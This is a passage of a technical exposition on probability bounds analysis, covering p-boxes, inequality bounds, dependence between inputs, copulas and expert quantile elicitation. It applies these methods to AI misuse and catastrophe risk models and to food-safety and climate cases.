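If the assessors know only that X lies between a and b, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a and the lower curve does so at b. Every exceedance probability in between can be anything from 0 to 1. If they also know the median, the box splits into two rectangles, because F can't be above 0.5 before the median or below 0.5 after it. Each further quantile adds another corner that the curve must pass through, as the 95th percentile does for S. (How to obtain quantiles from experts is the subject of a later section.)

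Knowing the mean gives a different kind of box. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ransomware attack on a small firm costs $100,000 on average and never more than $10 million. A cost of $1 million or more is most likely when every attack costs either exactly $1 million or nothing, because higher costs would add more to the average. If p is the probability of a $1 million cost, the average is p × $1 million. For this to equal $100,000, p must be 10%, so the probability of a cost of $1 million or more is at most 10%.

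By the same argument, if the minimum is a, the mean is μ and the maximum is b, the probability of reaching any level x between the mean and the maximum is at most (μ − a)/(x − a). For levels below the mean, the probability is at least (μ − x)/(b − x). For example, the probability of a cost above $50,000 must be at least 0.5%, because otherwise an average of $100,000 would require costs above the maximum. Ferson and colleagues credit this box to Rowe, who published it in 1988.

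If the maximum is unknown, the lower bound disappears but the upper bound remains. For a quantity that can't be negative, it becomes Markov's inequality:

P(X ≥ x) ≤ μ/x.

The inequality still holds if μ is only an upper limit on the mean. It fails if X has no lower limit, because a small chance of an enormous gain could then offset any losses in the mean.

The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. Knowing the variance as well as the mean gives Cantelli's inequality. To make a value at least t above the mean as likely as possible, put a probability p on μ + t and the rest on a single point below the mean. The two points balance only if the lower one is pt/(1 − p) below the mean, and the variance is then pt²/(1 − p). Setting this equal to σ² and solving for p gives

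P(X ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Suppose the standard deviation of the ransomware cost is $200,000, and we no longer assume a maximum of $10 million. The next table compares the bounds from the two inequalities with the exact values for a log-normal and a gamma distribution that have the same mean and standard deviation.

| Cost of at least | Markov | Cantelli | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
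| $200,000 | 50% | 80% | 12% | 15% |
| $1 million | 10% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.04% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 trillion |

Murray and colleagues named the log-normal and the gamma as alternatives for costs. The two distributions give nearly the same probability of a cost above $1 million, but their probabilities of a cost above $10 million differ by a factor of about 30 million. An analyst who knows only the mean and the standard deviation can't tell which is closer to the truth, but Cantelli's bound holds for both. At high costs, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the cost, while Markov's is inversely proportional to the cost itself. Markov's bound is tighter near the mean, so the analyst should use whichever is lower. For a cost with no maximum, the formulas in *Probability bound analysis* (Iskandar, 2020) do this by switching from Markov's bound to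 Cantelli's at μ + σ²/μ, which is $500,000 here.

Both inequalities require the true mean, and Cantelli's also requires the true variance. Ferson and colleagues remark that analysts rarely know the mean and variance of a quantity but nothing else about it. Estimating them from a sample can be badly misleading when the tail matters. In the earlier example, one incident in 100 kills a million people and the rest kill ten. Someone with records of 50 incidents would have a 61% chance of having seen none of the large ones. In that case they would estimate a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of zero, and Cantelli's inequality would give a large incident a probability of zero.

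An analyst with a random sample can instead use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method to draw a 95% confidence band around the whole observed distribution. Like any confidence interval, the band may fail to contain the true value, which here is the true distribution.

Knowing something about a distribution's shape can tighten a box without assuming a particular family of distributions. If the probability density falls steadily as costs rise from zero, a result by Barlow and Marshall halves Markov's bound. The probability of a cost of at least $1 million is then no more than 5%.

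### Propagation through a model

A risk model turns several inputs into one output, and the analyst wants a box for the output. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Cut the probability scale of each input, from 0 to 1, into slices.
2. Turn each slice into an interval of values. The left end comes from the upper curve at the bottom of the slice, and the right end from the lower curve at the top of the slice.
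3. Take every combination of one slice per input, and find the smallest and largest output that the model can produce from values in those intervals.
4. Give each combination a probability, and add up these probabilities to get the two curves for the output.

In the invented example, N × S is the expected number of successful attacks a year, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. The example gives a median and a 95th percentile for each input, so three slices per input are enough, with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. We assume for now that N and S are independent, so each combination's probability is the product of its two slices' probabilities.

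| | S up to 1 in 100,000 (50%) | S from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (45%) | S from 1 in 1,000 to 1 (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N up to 1 (50%) | 0 to 0.00001 (25%) | 0 to 0.001 (22.5%) | 0 to 1 (2.5%) |
| N from 1 to 10 (45%) | 0 to 0.0001 (22.5%) | 0.00001 to 0.01 (20.25%) | 0.001 to 10 (2.25%) |
| N above 10 (5%) | 0 or more (2.5%) | 0.0001 or more (2.25%) | 0.01 or more (0.25%) |

The probability of a rate above 0.005, or one successful attack every 200 years, is between 0.25% and 30%. The lower bound is the total probability of the combinations in which every possible output is above 0.005. Only the bottom right cell (0.25%) qualifies. The upper bound is the total probability of the combinations in which at least one possible output is above 0.005. These are the whole bottom row (5%), the other two cells in the right-hand column (4.75%) and the middle cell (20.25%).

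The probability is therefore between 0.25% and 30%. Log-normal distributions through the same quantiles would give 2.4%, which is well inside this range but about a twelfth of the upper bound.

Independence is an extra assumption, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models also make it. The next section drops this assumption. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues review methods for including whatever an analyst knows about dependence.

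Boxes with curved edges need more slices. The rule in the second step makes each interval slightly too wide, so a coarse calculation gives wider but still valid bounds. Ferson and colleagues use 100 slices per input, which means 10,000 combinations for a sum of two inputs. For a product of non-negative inputs, the smallest and largest outputs are easy to find because they come from the smallest and largest inputs, but a complicated model may need a separate search for each combination. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and only five slices each, there would be about 95 trillion.

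An input that appears more than once in a formula causes another difficulty. If two groups make N₁ and N₂ attempts with the same chance of success S, the number of successes is N₁ × S + N₂ × S. Treating the two appearances of S as independent would let S be high in one place and low in the other, and the resulting bounds might not contain the true distribution. Rewriting the formula as (N₁ + N₂) × S avoids this. If the formula can't be rewritten this way, the analyst has to use the same value of the input everywhere it appears.

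Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, applied the procedure to a decision about how many animals to test in an imported herd. The p-box for the infection probability runs from 0.0002 to 0.0032 with a median of 0.0016, and the p-box for the cost of an outbreak runs from 5 to 20 million with a mean of 10 million. The two inputs for the test's accuracy have ordinary distributions. If all four inputs are independent and the inspectors test ten animals, the median of the expected loss is between 0.31 and 2.91 million, and the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 48%. A simulation that used Beta distributions instead of p-boxes gave a median of 1.43 million. The p-boxes also include a choice made for convenience, because Iskandar assumed the median infection probability to prevent a vacuous result.

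### What a p-box leaves out

To reach the upper bound of 30%, the chance of success would have to take only three values: 1 in 100,000 with probability 50%, 1 in 1,000 with probability 45%, and 1 with probability 5%. The last value means a 5% chance that every attempt succeeds. The number of attempts would have to jump between values in a similar way. No assessor would find this distribution plausible, but the box includes it because it fits all the quantiles the assessors agreed on.

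As in the example with three outcomes, another judgement would narrow the range. If the assessors also agreed that the 80th percentile of S is 1 in 10,000, the upper bound would fall from 30% to 16.5%. They could also limit the distribution's shape, for instance by requiring a single peak.

A p-box can also lose some of what an analyst knows, because it records only upper and lower bounds on cumulative probabilities. Suppose an analyst knows that a defence will stop either more than 90% of attacks or less than 10%. The p-box for its success rate is the same as if the analyst knew nothing, because the two bounding curves can't show that rates between 10% and 90% are ruled out.

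The box for the ransomware cost loses information too. The cost has a mean of $100,000 and a maximum of $10 million, but the box's lower curve is a cumulative distribution with a mean of about $560,000. For each point on the curve, some distribution with the right mean reaches it, but no single distribution with that mean reaches them all. The box therefore gives the tightest possible bounds on the probability of exceeding any one cost, but its bounds on the average cost are too loose. An analyst who needs bounds on the mean should go back to the original information.

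When an analyst combines two boxes that both contain the true distribution, their overlap also contains it but may not be the tightest possible box. Suppose the ransomware cost has a median of $50,000 and a mean of $100,000. The median alone allows a probability of up to 50% for a cost of $1 million or more, and the mean alone allows up to 10%, so the overlap allows 10%. But half of all attacks must cost at least $50,000, which accounts for at least $25,000 of the mean. Using both facts together lowers the bound to 7.9%.

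### Interval analysis and Monte Carlo simulation

Interval analysis calculates the smallest and largest output from the smallest and largest values of the inputs, without using probabilities. It gives the same answer as a p-box calculation in which every input has only a range. Its bounds are safe but often too wide to be informative. For example, if the assessors knew only that S is between 0 and 1 and that N isn't negative, the rate of successful attacks could be any number from zero upwards.

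Monte Carlo simulation is the opposite case, in which every input has an exact distribution. The two curves of each box then coincide, and the intervals shrink to points as the slices get thinner, so the p-box calculation approaches the single distribution that a simulation would produce. A model can also mix the two kinds of input. The herd model does this by drawing random values for the inputs with exact distributions and calculating bounds over the rest for each draw.

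Analysts who know only a range often run a simulation that treats all values in it as equally likely. This can make large outputs look improbable without any evidence that they are. For example, an attack might have two steps, each with an unknown chance of success between 0 and 1. If the analyst gives each chance a uniform distribution and treats them as independent, the probability that the overall chance of success exceeds 80% is about 2%. If the analyst assumes only the ranges, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

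The choice of distribution can also affect a practical conclusion. Iskandar reworked a published comparison of computer-assisted and conventional knee replacement that had little or no data for several inputs. With exact distributions, the computer-assisted operation was always worth its cost at £30,000 per year of healthy life gained. With p-boxes over the same ranges, it was not worth its cost in a small part of the result. When Iskandar widened the ranges tenfold, the possible net loss grew to at least £600,000.

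The knee study also shows how much a p-box depends on its end points. Ferson and colleagues warn that a range should cover every possible value, which usually makes it wider than the range of likely or observed values.

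## Dependence between the parts of a risk model

The upper bound of 30% in the last section relied on the number of attempts and the chance of success being independent. Without this assumption, the analyst has to consider two kinds of dependence that people often confuse. The first is between events. For example, attackers who get past one defence may be more likely than others to get past the next. The second is between the analyst's own errors. Someone who underestimates the chance of success may also have underestimated the number of attempts. An analyst can model the dependence between events correctly and still get the dependence between errors wrong.

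### Steps that must all happen

Many risk models describe a catastrophe as a chain of k steps that must all happen. If an analyst knows the probability of each step but nothing about how the steps are related, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ probability of all steps ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ).

These are the Fréchet bounds, and the formula for two events in the section on imprecise probability is the case k = 2. The upper bound holds because the chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' probabilities of failure.

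Six steps with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of 1/64, or 1.6%, if they are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the steps always happen together, and 0 if two of them exclude each other. The lower bound is above 0 when the steps are likely enough. For six steps at 90%, the range is 40% to 90%, and independence gives 53%.

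When several alternative routes lead to the same harm, the probability that at least one succeeds lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities. For six routes at 1% each, that range is 1% to 6%, and assuming independence gives 5.9%. Assuming independence therefore puts the risk near its upper bound when the alternatives are all unlikely. If the harm instead requires every step in a chain of unlikely steps, the same assumption puts the risk near its lower bound.

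Multiplying the probabilities of a chain requires no independence if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. For two steps, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Repeating this for every further step gives the exact probability of the chain, however the steps depend on each other. But the product can be wrong if experts give unconditional probabilities and the analyst multiplies those instead.

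Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of six steps with 90% probability, while the other half are unskilled and complete each with 10% probability. An expert who considers each step separately will correctly estimate 50% every time, and multiplying the six estimates gives 1.6%. But the attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled, so the probability of the second step given the first is 82%. The remaining conditional probabilities are 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, so the true probability of completing all six steps is 26.6%, or 17 times that product.

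Experts can also make the opposite mistake and count the same obstacle twice. This happens if the first step already screens out unskilled attackers, but an expert lowers the probability of the fourth step because many attackers lack skill. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier one. Where a common cause such as skill affects several steps, they suggest modelling it as a separate factor that all those steps depend on. In the example, this means calculating the chain's probability once for skilled attackers and once for unskilled ones, then averaging the results.

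Alternative routes need similar care if they share a step. Suppose two routes both require malware that an attacker has a 50% chance of building, and each has one further step with a 50% chance of success. Each route then has a 25% chance of working, and treating them as independent gives a 44% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 37.5%, because both routes fail if the attacker can't build the malware. It is the 50% chance of building the malware multiplied by the 75% chance that at least one of the further steps succeeds. Murray and colleagues calculate shared steps separately for this reason.

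### Errors that go together

Conditional probabilities account for dependence between events, but the analyst may be wrong about their values. Suppose now that all attackers are alike, and that the analyst considers each of the six conditional probabilities equally likely to be 10% or 90%. For any given set of six values, multiplying them gives the exact joint probability.

If the errors are independent, the probability that all six values are 90% is 1/64, and the chain's average probability is 1.6%. But one unknown fact, such as the general quality of the defences, might make all six values high or all six low, in which case the average is 26.6%. The arithmetic is the same as for the two kinds of attacker, but with a mixture of attackers about a quarter of attempts succeed, whereas with uncertain defences either about half succeed or almost none do, and the analyst doesn't know which.

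The effect is larger in the invented example because its inputs are so uncertain. To calculate it, we need a shape for each distribution, so suppose that N, S and H are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The two agreed quantiles then determine each distribution. The 95th percentile is 10 times the median for N, and 100 times the median for both S and H. The median of L, the expected number of deaths a year, is 1 × 1/100,000 × 100, or 0.001.

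If the inputs are independent, these distances combine like the sides of a box and its diagonal:

√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3.

The 95th percentile of L is therefore 1 death a year, three powers of ten above its median. If the inputs rise and fall together, the distances add up to five powers of ten, and the 95th percentile is 100 deaths a year. The probability that L exceeds 100 is about 0.3% if the inputs are independent and 5% if they move together. The three input distributions are the same in both calculations.

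Intermediate cases fall in between. If the logarithms of every two inputs have the same correlation r, the distance is √(9 + 16r).

| Correlation | 95th percentile of L | Probability that L exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 38 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

The mean of L is even more sensitive. The log-normal curve for the chance of success runs past 1, so we cap it there. The mean is then about 6 deaths a year if the inputs are independent and about 440,000 if they move together. Roughly four-fifths of the larger figure comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 50,000, in which every attempt succeeds and kills millions. Nobody asked the assessors about events that improbable, so the larger figure mostly reflects the log-normal shape.

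There are good reasons to expect positive dependence. If the AI model turns out to be more useful to attackers than the assessors thought, more people may try an attack, more of them may succeed, and each success may do more harm. Some dependence could be negative, for example if small attacks succeed most easily. With a correlation of −0.5 between S and H, and N independent of both, the 95th percentile of L falls to 0.17 deaths a year, so assuming independence would overstate it.

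Inputs that move together are often not the worst case for exceedance probabilities. An example is S × H, the expected deaths per attempt, with a threshold of 10, the product of the two 95th percentiles. The probability that S × H exceeds 10 is 1% if S and H are independent and 5% if they move together. It rises to 10% if the top tenth of S always occurs with the top tenth of H but in reverse order, so that the highest values of S go with the lowest values of H in that tenth. S × H is then at least 10 throughout the tenth. The probability is lower when S and H move together because some extreme values are paired with each other, although one extreme value with a less extreme one would have been enough. With all three inputs, the probability that L exceeds 100 is at most 15% under any dependence, a limit that the next section derives from the quantiles alone.

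### Why most AI risk models assume independence

Specifying dependence takes a lot of work. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. A cyberattack model that used all 14 objectives in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, plus the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage, would have 17 inputs and 136 pairs. Even specifying the dependence within every pair may not determine the dependence among all the inputs. If someone tosses two fair coins, any two of the events "first coin heads", "second coin heads" and "both coins match" are independent. But the probability of all three is 1/4, instead of the 1/8 it would be if all three were independent together, because two heads always match.

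Jackson and colleagues call the assumption of independence "rarely justified". AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. But they point out that each dependence an analyst adds requires new parameters, and uncertainty about those parameters can defeat the purpose of adding it. They see this as a strong practical argument for models with few inputs.

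Murray and colleagues capture part of the dependence by taking every value in a simulation round from the same expert. One expert's high estimate of the number of attackers is therefore paired with that expert's high estimate of the damage, which preserves the pattern of disagreement between experts. The method does less to account for errors within one expert's answers, such as a general underestimate of what AI can do, because the values drawn from that expert's curves vary independently unless the model contains a common cause. The simulation doesn't capture errors that all the experts share.

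### Copulas

An analyst who wants to model dependence can use a copula, which describes the dependence between inputs separately from their individual distributions. Touzet and colleagues list copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk. Murray and colleagues mention them for cases where nobody can identify a common cause, but leave them out of their cyber models for simplicity.

To build a copula, replace each value of an input with its rank, which is the probability of a value no higher than that. A value at the 95th percentile has a rank of 0.95. For two inputs, the copula C(u, v) is the probability that the first rank is at most u and the second is at most v. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution of two quantities can be written as

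F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two cumulative distributions. For independent inputs, C is u × v. If they rise and fall together, C is min(u, v), and if one always falls as the other rises, C is max(0, u + v − 1). The last two expressions are the Fréchet bounds again, and every copula lies between them.

The table of correlations above used a Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from a joint normal distribution. This choice matters for extreme outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, if one input is above its 95th percentile, the other has a 24% chance of being above its own. At the 99.9th percentile the chance is only about 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero at higher percentiles. Other copulas, such as the t-copula, keep the extremes linked. An analyst without data on joint extremes therefore faces the same problem in choosing a copula as in choosing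 the shape of a distribution. Iskandar suggests a Gaussian copula when there is evidence about correlation, a t-copula when there is evidence that extremes occur together, and Fréchet bounds when there is no evidence about dependence.

### Bounds over every possible dependence

Iskandar's method for unknown dependence starts from the grid in the last section, in which each cell combines one slice of each input. The dependence affects only the cells' probabilities, not the slices or the range of outputs within a cell. With a copula C, the analyst calculates each cell's probability from the values of C at its corners instead of multiplying the slices' probabilities. If the dependence is unknown, the cell probabilities are also unknown, but those in each row or column must still add up to the probability of its slice.

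Finding the largest and smallest exceedance probability is then a linear programming problem, meaning that a computer maximises or minimises a sum under linear constraints. The example of N × S is small enough to solve by hand. We want the largest possible probability that the rate of successful attacks exceeds 0.005 a year. The following cell probabilities achieve it:

| | S up to 1 in 100,000 (50%) | S from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (45%) | S from 1 in 1,000 to 1 (5%) |
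|---|---|---|---|
| N up to 1 (50%) | 45% | 0 | 5% |
| N from 1 to 10 (45%) | 0 | 45% | 0 |
| N above 10 (5%) | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The rate can exceed 0.005 in every cell with a positive probability except the top left one, so the upper bound is 55%. No arrangement can give a higher probability, because when N is at most 1, the rate can exceed 0.005 only if S is in its top slice. That slice has a probability of 5%, which always leaves a probability of at least 45% that the rate cannot exceed 0.005. The lower bound is 0, because the bottom right cell, the only one in which the rate must exceed 0.005, can have a probability of zero. Dropping the assumption of independence therefore widens the range from 0.25% to 30% to 0 to 55%. If N and S rise and fall together, the range is 5% to 50%.

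Iskandar tested the method on the herd-inspection model from the last section. The model has two pairs of inputs. The first pair is the infection probability and the outbreak cost. The second is the share of infected animals and the share of healthy animals that the test classifies correctly. Cutting each of the four inputs into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells. Eleven scenarios make different assumptions about dependence within and between the pairs. The table shows four of them.

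| Dependence | Upper bound on the median loss | Upper bound on the probability of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 2.91 million | 47.7% |
| Gaussian copula for infection and cost, the rest independent | 2.86 million | 46.4% |
| Unknown for infection and cost, the rest independent | 3.02 million | 50.2% |
| Unknown between the two pairs, specified within each | 3.08 million | 52.5% |

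The last row has the highest upper bounds of all eleven scenarios. The upper bound on the exceedance probability ranges from 46.2% to 52.5% across the scenarios. The lower bounds stay at 0.31 million for the median and zero for the exceedance probability. Iskandar concludes that dependence mainly affects the pessimistic side of the result.

But the shifts are small compared with those in the invented example. One likely reason is that the boxes for infection and cost are already so wide that dependence can't add much. Another is that 3 million is close to the upper bound on the median, whereas dependence has its largest relative effect far out in the tail. The herd model is therefore weak evidence that dependence can be ignored in a model of catastrophic risk.

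Two of the upper bounds on the median are slightly inconsistent. One scenario leaves the dependence unknown within both pairs, and another leaves it unknown only for infection and cost, with a Gaussian copula for the test. The first allows everything that the second does, so its upper bound should be at least as high, but it is 2.97 million and the second's is 3.02 million. This suggests that differences of a few hundredths of a million are within the numerical error. No scenario leaves the dependence unknown everywhere at once, so 52.5% is not a bound for every possible dependence.

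A larger model would be much harder to calculate. With 20 inputs, the copula method needs over a million corner values for each cell, and linear programming needs an unknown for every cell. Iskandar proposes calculating only a sample of the cells, but acknowledges that the resulting error needs more study. The paper's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on computing power, is to treat independence as a substantive assumption that needs to be justified, and to test how much the conclusion changes without it.

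### A test case: "Dissolving" AI risk

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered in a 2022 contest run by a charitable funder called the Future Fund, shows how much a risk estimate can depend on independent sampling. It estimates the probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, given that someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities. The estimate uses a chain of six steps adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One step is that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and another is that a power-seeking AI gains enough power to disempower humanity.

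The essay's author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives a risk of 18.7%. The author then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. The method picks one answer at random for each step, usually from six different respondents, and multiplies the six answers. The 5,000 simulated risks had a geometric mean of 1.6%, and about half were below 3%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that most experts overestimate it by almost a factor of ten.

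A low probability at any one step makes the product low, and high probabilities at the other steps can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore tends to produce many low products and a few high ones.

However, the overall probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary mean of the simulated risks, about 9.7%, and someone placing a bet should use that figure. The 1.6% figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to very small values. The essay reports that about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and these worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. When draws are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so spreading out the answers for a step while keeping their mean the same doesn't lower the overall probability.

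The independent draws also affect the shape of the distribution. Suppose one of two respondents answers 10% for every step and the other answers 90%. Their estimates of the total risk are one in a million and 53%. If the computer keeps each person's answers together, half of the simulated risks are below 3%. If it draws each answer independently, 89% are below 3%, and only one in 64 is as high as 53%. Most of the simulated worlds then contain a combination of answers that neither respondent gave.

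The real survey's respondents differed less consistently than this, but their answers were still correlated. Multiplying each person's own six answers gives a geometric mean of about 2.3% and an ordinary mean of about 17%. Mixing answers from different people cut the ordinary mean almost in half. The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The correlation doesn't prove that the steps themselves are related, since it may only show that some people are generally more pessimistic. But the simulation is supposed to represent what this community believes, and discarding the links between a person's answers removes part of those beliefs.

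Another objection is that a chain in which every step is necessary tends to produce a low probability, and adding uncertain steps lowers it further. The author found only one published model that gave a probability for each step, so the essay has no results for other structures. As a check, the author merged steps until four were left. Very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This check doesn't settle the matter, because the shorter chain still has no alternative routes to a catastrophe.

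The essay notes one omission of this kind. Its model assumes that only one such AI is ever built, but containing one system doesn't guarantee that people will contain the next. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 systems each carry a risk of 1.6%. If their failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 28%. If we know nothing about their dependence, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 1.6%, if the systems can only fail all together, to 32%, if no two can fail together.

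## Asking experts for a few quantiles

The grids and linear programs in the last section become unmanageable when a model has many inputs. A simpler method needs only one statement about each input, such as "there is at most a 5% chance of more than 10 attempts a year". In partial-quantile elicitation, the analyst asks experts for a few such statements that they are prepared to defend, and doesn't fit a curve to their answers. If the experts' statements are true, the resulting bound on the output holds whatever the shapes of the inputs' distributions and however the inputs depend on each other.

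### Partial statements instead of fitted curves

Analysts more commonly ask for three quantiles, typically the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and fit a distribution to them. The fitted curve fills in everything the expert didn't state, including the tail, so the choice of curve can affect the result. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* estimates how likely the world is to pass the temperatures at which the Greenland ice sheet and the Arctic summer sea ice would be lost. It assumes a log-normal distribution for Greenland's threshold and a normal one for the sea ice, but acknowledges that nobody knows the true distributions. The probabilities changed when the researchers switched to uniform distributions, from 1 to 4 degrees for Greenland and from 1.95 to 2.95 degrees for the sea ice.

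In a partial elicitation, an expert who says "at most 5%" doesn't have to choose between 5% and 1%, or describe what happens beyond the limit. The analyst can fix the probability and ask for the value, or fix the value and ask for the probability. Fixing the value is convenient when a particular value matters for the decision, and it makes several experts' answers easier to combine.

### The sum rule

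Suppose a risk model has inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and an output g that never falls when an input rises. For each input, an expert gives a limit cᵢ and states that the probability of exceeding it is at most qᵢ. If every input stays within its limit, the output can't be higher than g(c₁, …, cₙ). The output can therefore exceed that value only if at least one input exceeds its limit. As with the alternative routes in the last section, the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so

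P(g(X₁, …, Xₙ) > g(c₁, …, cₙ)) ≤ q₁ + … + qₙ.

In the invented example, the 95th percentiles are 10 attempts a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and 10,000 deaths per success. At these values, L is 10 × 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. The probability that L exceeds 100 is therefore at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%.

The agreed quantiles alone cannot give an upper bound below 15%. Each of the three inputs could be slightly above its limit 5% of the time, with the other two exactly at theirs, which fits everything the assessors agreed on. These cases together make up 15% of the time, and L is above 100 in all of them.

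Knowing that the inputs are independent lowers the bound only from 15% to 14.3%, because all three then stay within their limits with a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. The reduction is small because the sum of 15% overcounts only the cases where two or three inputs exceed their limits, which are rare. Using the medians as well would lower the bound for independent inputs to 13%, because L can't exceed 100 if there is at most one attempt a year and at most 100 deaths per success. The log-normal curves in the last section gave only 0.3% for independent inputs, so nearly all of the difference between 0.3% and 15% comes from the assumed shapes.

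For a bound of 5%, the assessors need limits that each input exceeds with a probability of at most a third of 5%, or about 1.7%. These limits are higher, so the bound applies to a higher value of L. If they settled on 20 attempts, a 1 in 250 chance of success and 40,000 deaths, for example, they could state that L exceeds 3,200 with a probability of at most 5%. Any split that adds up to 5% works, so they could instead use 3% for the input they know least about and 1% for each of the others.

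The rule gets weaker as a model gains inputs. With 20 inputs and limits at the 95th percentile, the 5% chances of exceeding each limit add up to 100%, so the bound is uninformative. If the inputs were independent, the bound would fall to 64%. This weakening adds to the case Jackson and colleagues make for models with few inputs.

Some inputs, such as the share of attacks that a defence stops, lower the risk when they rise. For these, the expert gives a lower limit and the probability that the input falls below it.

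### The European Food Safety Authority's procedure

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, includes this rule in its general guidance, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). In the guidance's example, if the concentration of a substance has less than a 10% chance of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and consumption has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2 kg a day, then intake has less than a 15% chance of exceeding 2 mg a day.

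The assessors first divide the problem into parts and define each quantity precisely enough that a study could, in principle, determine its value. They then state a probability bound for each part, using either their own figures or a scale of nine ranges that runs from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). Choosing 1–5%, for instance, means they believe they would settle on a figure in that range if they took more time. Assessors who are very unsure can start with all nine ranges and cross out those that aren't credible. If they can't cross out any, they have to report the answer as unknown.

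After adding up the probabilities, the assessors consider what the calculation left out, such as errors in the structure of the model, and adjust the result by judgement. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to stay too close to the calculated figure when making this adjustment. Assessors must also list any uncertainty that they can't quantify at all. They must not describe it as minor or unlikely, because anyone able to make that judgement could also give a rough probability. If the final bound is too weak to support a decision, they can try different limits or move to full distributions.

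*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) works through a case involving melamine, an industrial chemical found in milk powder from China. The aim is to bound the worst-case daily dose for one-year-olds who eat chocolate made with the powder. The dose per kilogram of body weight is the concentration of melamine in the powder, times the powder's share of the chocolate, times the amount of chocolate eaten, divided by the child's weight.

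| Input | Limit | Probability of a worse value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration in the powder | 3,750 mg/kg | at most 3.5% |
| Highest share of powder in the chocolate | 0.295 | at most 2% |
| Most chocolate eaten in a day | 0.095 kg | at most 2.5% |
| Lowest body weight | 5.6 kg | at most 2% |

The limits give a dose of 18.8 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the probabilities add up to 10%, so the worst-case dose has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 18.8 mg per kilogram.

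A second calculation bounds the 95th percentile of the dose by applying the rule twice. The first application accounts for variation between children and between products. Concentration is above its 98th percentile in 2% of cases, and each of the other three factors is worse than its 99th percentile in 1% of cases. At most 5% of doses can therefore exceed the product of these four percentiles, so the 95th percentile of the dose is no higher than that product. (The published text reverses this inequality.) The second application accounts for the assessors' uncertainty about the four percentiles. Each percentile has at most a 2.5% chance of being worse than a stated limit, so there is at most a 10% chance that the 95th percentile of the dose exceeds 13.9 mg. A risk model for AI would need the same two steps to bound the deaths in a bad year, because L is only a yearly average.

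The melamine case demonstrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the elicitation, because the limits came from distributions the team had already chosen for a simulation. Benford and colleagues expect real experts to give rounder probabilities, such as 10%, 5% or 1%. EFSA also uses experts' ranges without any calculation. For *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, five experts separately stated how certain they were of each of five conclusions, then reached a consensus in a meeting.

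### Expert bounds on climate tipping points

Experts can also give bounds on the probability of a catastrophe itself. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked scientists for lower and upper probabilities of triggering five events: a drastic weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions.

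The survey ran from October 2005 to April 2006. It defined each event by its final state, which for the Amazon meant that at least half of the forest's area had turned into drier forest, savannah or grassland. Participants considered three ranges of warming up to the year 2200. To reduce overconfidence, the questionnaire asked for numbers last. Participants first judged whether an event was more likely to be triggered than not, then ruled out verbal categories of probability that conflicted with their beliefs, and then gave cautious lower and upper figures. They could revise their answers after seeing the compiled results. Of the 52 participants, nine declined to give any probabilities.

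The other 43 gave very wide intervals, a third of which covered at least half of the range from 0 to 1. The lower probability was zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming.

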